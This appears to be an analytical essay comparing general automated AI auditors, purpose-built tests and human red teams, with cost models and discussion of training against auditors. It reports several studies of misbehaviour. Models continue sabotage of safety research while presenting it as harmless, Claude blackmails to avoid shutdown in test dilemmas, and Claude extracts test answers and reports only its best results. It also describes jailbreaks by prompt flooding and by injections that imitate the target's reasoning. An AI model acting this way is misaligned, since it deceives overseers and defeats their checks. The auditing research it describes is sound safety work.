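2. Adapting an existing auditor to a new model costs less than building another.
3. Enough models need testing to repay the cost of building it.
4. The failures it finds are worth knowing about.

The evidence that skill transfers is stronger for attackers given a goal than for auditors that have to work out what is wrong. Trained attackers usually beat untrained ones on unfamiliar models, but no tool on AuditBench clearly helped across all four ways the target models were trained.

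Adapting an auditor seems to take less work than starting again. When Anthropic released Petri, it compared using the tool with building a test by hand. Either way, a researcher has to form a hypothesis and design scenarios. Building the test by hand then takes four more steps, which include inventing a company's emails and tools, running the models and reading the transcripts. Petri combines these four steps into one. But adaptation still takes some work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. AISI had to add its own software to make the setting resemble an AI company.

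There are more models to test than there are releases, because the same model can behave very differently under different instructions. Helm and colleagues gave a small Gemma model 100 sets of developer instructions. Depending on the instructions, 22.1% to 79.6% of attacks got past its refusals.

It is harder to establish whether the findings matter. An auditor finds failures in simulated situations, and Anthropic accepts that tests like Petri are "only proxies for real-world misalignment". The findings also have no value unless a developer acts on them.

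### The case for specific auditors and human testers

The opposing argument has the same form:

1. The most serious failures depend on the details of one system, such as its tools and what it could damage.
2. Purpose-built auditors and people find failures of this kind that a general auditor misses.
3. Few systems could do serious harm, so testing each of them separately is affordable.
4. Missing one such failure costs more than a good deal of duplicated work.

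AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* shows what a specialised test can add. It describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. None of the four Claude models tested began to sabotage the research unprompted. In a second test, each model took over work that another model had already begun to sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued, it often reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as harmless. A tester working from a general list of concerns might not have thought of the second test, though AISI notes that models may never meet this situation in practice.

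People also had to check the results. The automatic graders flagged some cases as unprompted sabotage, but reviewers read them and found that the graders were wrong.

Human testers can be fast, too. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. But the team also automates some of its work. When another model refused a dangerous request, the testers used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. GPT-Red's success against human testers in the competition scenarios also gives reason to doubt that people will usually find more than a machine when the goal is already clear.

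Each argument can be right for some systems. A general auditor may be enough for a minor update to a shopping assistant, while a model that helps write its developer's security software may need a specialised auditor. The disagreement is mostly about how many systems there are of each kind and how much a general auditor misses.

### When a general auditor costs less

Let G be the fixed cost of building a general auditor, a the cost of adapting it to each model, and s the cost of each purpose-built auditor. Testing n models costs G + an with the general auditor and sn with purpose-built ones. The general auditor is therefore cheaper when

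n > G / (s − a).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the general auditor takes 600 working days to build and 5 days to adapt to each model, while a purpose-built auditor takes 35 days per model. The general auditor then saves 30 days per model, so it takes less work overall once there are more than 20 models.

This assumes that both find the same failures. If the general auditor misses more, let d be the average cost per model of the additional failures it misses. The condition becomes

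n > G / (s − a − d).

The table shows the effect if each missed failure costs ten working days to deal with later.

| Additional failures missed per model | Saving per model, in days | Models needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | Never breaks even |

Rare but very harmful failures can have the same effect. Suppose one model in a hundred has a failure that would mean 3,000 days of lost work, and only a purpose-built auditor would catch it. Then d is 30, and the general auditor never saves time overall. But d can also be negative, because a developer can put far more effort into one general auditor, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and that auditor may find more than anything a tester could build in 35 days.

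A general auditor also needs upkeep after it is built, however many models it tests. Anthropic added 70 scenarios to Petri three months after releasing it, and later made major changes to its design for the third version. If upkeep took 120 days a year, a tester would need to audit four models a year just to make up that time, or twelve if the auditor missed two additional failures per model.

Shared software also reduces the work of building purpose-built auditors, which can weaken the case for a general one. AISI offers Inspect, a free toolkit for running and scoring tests of AI models, and a companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. If a toolkit like this cut the work of building a general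 auditor from 600 days to 400, and a purpose-built one from 35 to 20, the general auditor would have to be used on 27 models, instead of just over 20, to save time overall.

### Shared blind spots

If two auditors each miss 20% of a model's failures, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Using the same auditor twice may still miss 20%, because the auditor looks in the same places both times. A second run helps only with failures that the auditor missed by chance.

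Most pairs of auditors probably fall between these extremes. If their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16ρ,

which is 12% when ρ is 0.5. Auditors built on similar language models may well have correlated misses, since such models often make the same mistakes. Anthropic redesigned Petri so that users can change the auditor model separately from the target. That is an easy way to add some variety, but two versions with the same seeds and the same judge could still overlook the same things.

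Different methods can complement each other. On AuditBench, Petri's summaries made some behaviours easier to find and others harder. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest using Petri alongside ordinary questioning for behaviours that emerge over several turns.

Using the figures from the cost comparison, a second general auditor for 30 models would take another 600 + 30 × 5 = 750 days, or 25 days per model. If each model has ten serious failures and the two auditors are independent, the second would catch another 1.6 failures per model, at about 16 days each. It would be worth building if a missed failure loses 20 days of work, but not if it loses ten.

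Independent auditors are even more valuable if models share failures. Suppose five developers' models all have the same fault, and each developer's auditor has a 20% chance of missing it. If the auditors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03%, and a developer who finds it can warn the others. If all five developers use the same auditor, the chance could be as high as 20%.

### Models trained against their own auditor

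An auditor becomes less informative when a developer uses its findings to train the model. Suppose a model has 100 failures and the auditor finds 80 of them. The developer trains the model until those 80 disappear, and the auditor then finds nothing, although 20 failures remain. A second auditor that also misses 20% of failures, but independently of the first, would find about 16 of those 20.

Training can also hide a problem without solving it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a test that puts Claude in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using more of these answers reduced it to about 1%.

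But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on automated audits that were not used in training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both released models, on similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

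Training on examples in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice worked better. It produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. Because the examples looked so unlike the test, good test results were stronger evidence that the model's behaviour had improved in general.

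OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to grade it. Wallace and colleagues report results on six sets of direct prompt injections, and GPT-Red wrote the attacks in five of them. One type of attack imitates the target's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, which shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist a style of attack that GPT-Red often uses. Tests on attacks by humans are a better check of GPT-5.6, because new attacks from GPT-Red may miss the same weaknesses as its old ones.

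The remedy is a held-out auditor, which the developer doesn't use to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Anthropic did something similar when it had Claude look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. Claude could see its scores on some benchmarks while it worked. Anthropic then tested the best methods on withheld benchmarks and on Petri, and found that they still worked, including on models up to 4.7 times larger.

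A held-out auditor has to be kept out of reach of automated researchers too. In the same project, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Claude has extracted test answers from a remote server and reported only its best results. Even without cheating, a held-out auditor gradually becomes less useful as an independent test, because each time a developer changes the model in response to its results, the auditor becomes a little more like part of the training.

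### A map of model behaviour

Testers could save effort if a few questions were enough to show which models need a full audit. Helm and colleagues tried this by placing models that answer similarly close together on a map.

Each model answers the same m prompts. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. If μᵢ contains all the lists for model i, the distance between models i and j is

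‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ / √m.

A program then places the models in an eight-dimensional space, preserving these distances as closely as possible. The prediction for a new model comes from the known attack success rates of the models near it.

Helm and colleagues had the answers of 79 models to 2,622 prompts. They treated 50 models as already tested and 29 as new, and repeated this with 200 random splits. They estimated the attack success rate for each new model from the map, from a count of successful attacks among the few prompts it had answered, and from a weighted average of the two. The average gave the count a weight of 11% with one prompt and 73% with 50.

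They then tried to pick out the quarter of models that were easiest to jailbreak. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for guessing. The weighted average scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50, which is 98% fewer than in the full test.

Most of that saving comes from using fewer prompts, not from the map. Adding the map to the direct count reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by 4.9 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.2 points with 50. A sample of 50 is already fairly accurate. If 40% of attacks succeed on a model, the standard error is about 7 points with 50 prompts and 22 points with five.

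A map also saves little money on tests this simple. The experiments on reusing defences took about 1.5 million queries and cost about $1,000, so at the same average price, running all 2,622 prompts would cost less than two dollars per model. A map would be much more useful if each question were a long conversation with an automated auditor, or if people had to judge the answers, but Helm and colleagues tested only single messages.

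They also used the map to reuse defences, each of which is an example of an attack and a refusal placed before the user's message. They tried 220 defences on each of 23 models and kept the best one for each model. They then tested these defences on 44 other models with 550 attacks. The defence from the nearest model on the map beat one from the same provider on 18 of the 44, typically by 7.5 points, and did worse on 15, typically by 1.4 points. Defences from three well-chosen models gave most of the benefit of using all 23.

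The map mattered less for the Gemma model with 100 sets of instructions. Of the 21 versions used to develop defences, 10 had the same best example, and that example also worked well on most of the other versions. Choosing by the map improved the result by only 1.1 points over choosing at random.

These defence results count any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. This favours the defence, because an example of a refusal encourages the model to use such phrases even when it goes on to help. Using the map to decide which models to audit is also risky, because a model with a well-hidden behaviour might answer ordinary prompts just as a safe model does and so appear among the safe ones.

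### Mixed arrangements

Testers already combine general tools, specialised tests and people. In its 2025 guidance, AISI advises developers to involve outside testers and to collect several kinds of evidence about their safeguards, such as results from red teaming, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. NIST, which works with independent testers and developers, still lists how attacks do and do not transfer between models as a hard problem in testing AI security.

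Anthropic tested one combination directly. A person working with an automated auditor examined five models, correctly identified the three that were openly trying to sabotage its work, and cleared the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but a method that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. Subtler saboteurs would also be harder to find.

Combining a general auditor with a few purpose-built ones need not take much longer than using the general auditor alone. With the earlier figures, using the general auditor on 30 models takes 750 days. Adding purpose-built auditors for the three most dangerous models raises this to 855, while building one for every model takes 1,050. The main difficulty is choosing those three. A model's capabilities and access are probably better guides than its score on the general audit, since a low score may only mean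 that the auditor missed something.

### Who would pay

A shared auditor can save time overall even when no single developer has a reason to build it. Suppose six developers each have five models. A developer working alone would spend 625 days building a general auditor and adapting it to its models, but only 175 days on purpose-built auditors. If all six split the work of building the general auditor, each spends 100 days on its share and 25 on adaptation, which saves 50 days. But if the finished auditor is available to everyone, each developer would save more time by letting the other five build it.

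Funding for shared tools has so far come from several sources. Anthropic developed Petri, and said that giving it to Meridian Labs would keep it independent of any one developer, so that others would see its results as neutral. The British government funds AISI, which created Inspect. The collection of ready-made tests for Inspect has sought donations through Manifund, a charitable funding site, although British and American government institutes use the tests.

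Governments could also share the cost. AISI belongs to a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare testing tools and had just finished its first guidance on best practice. Its members share methods but have no joint budget for a common auditor. Pooled funding does have a precedent in a related area, as AISI says a coalition that funds AI alignment research had raised £27 million by February 2026.

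Another option is to charge developers a fee for each model tested. This would be fairer than relying on one company's generosity, but someone other than the developer would have to choose the auditor, because developers have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

The funder also has to decide how much to publish. An open auditor is free to use and lets outsiders check its methods, but developers can train against it, even by accident if its scenarios end up in their training data. The funder could publish the software and keep some of the scenarios private. It could also pay for a common toolkit and two or three separately built auditors instead of one. This would cost more, but developers would not all miss the same failures.
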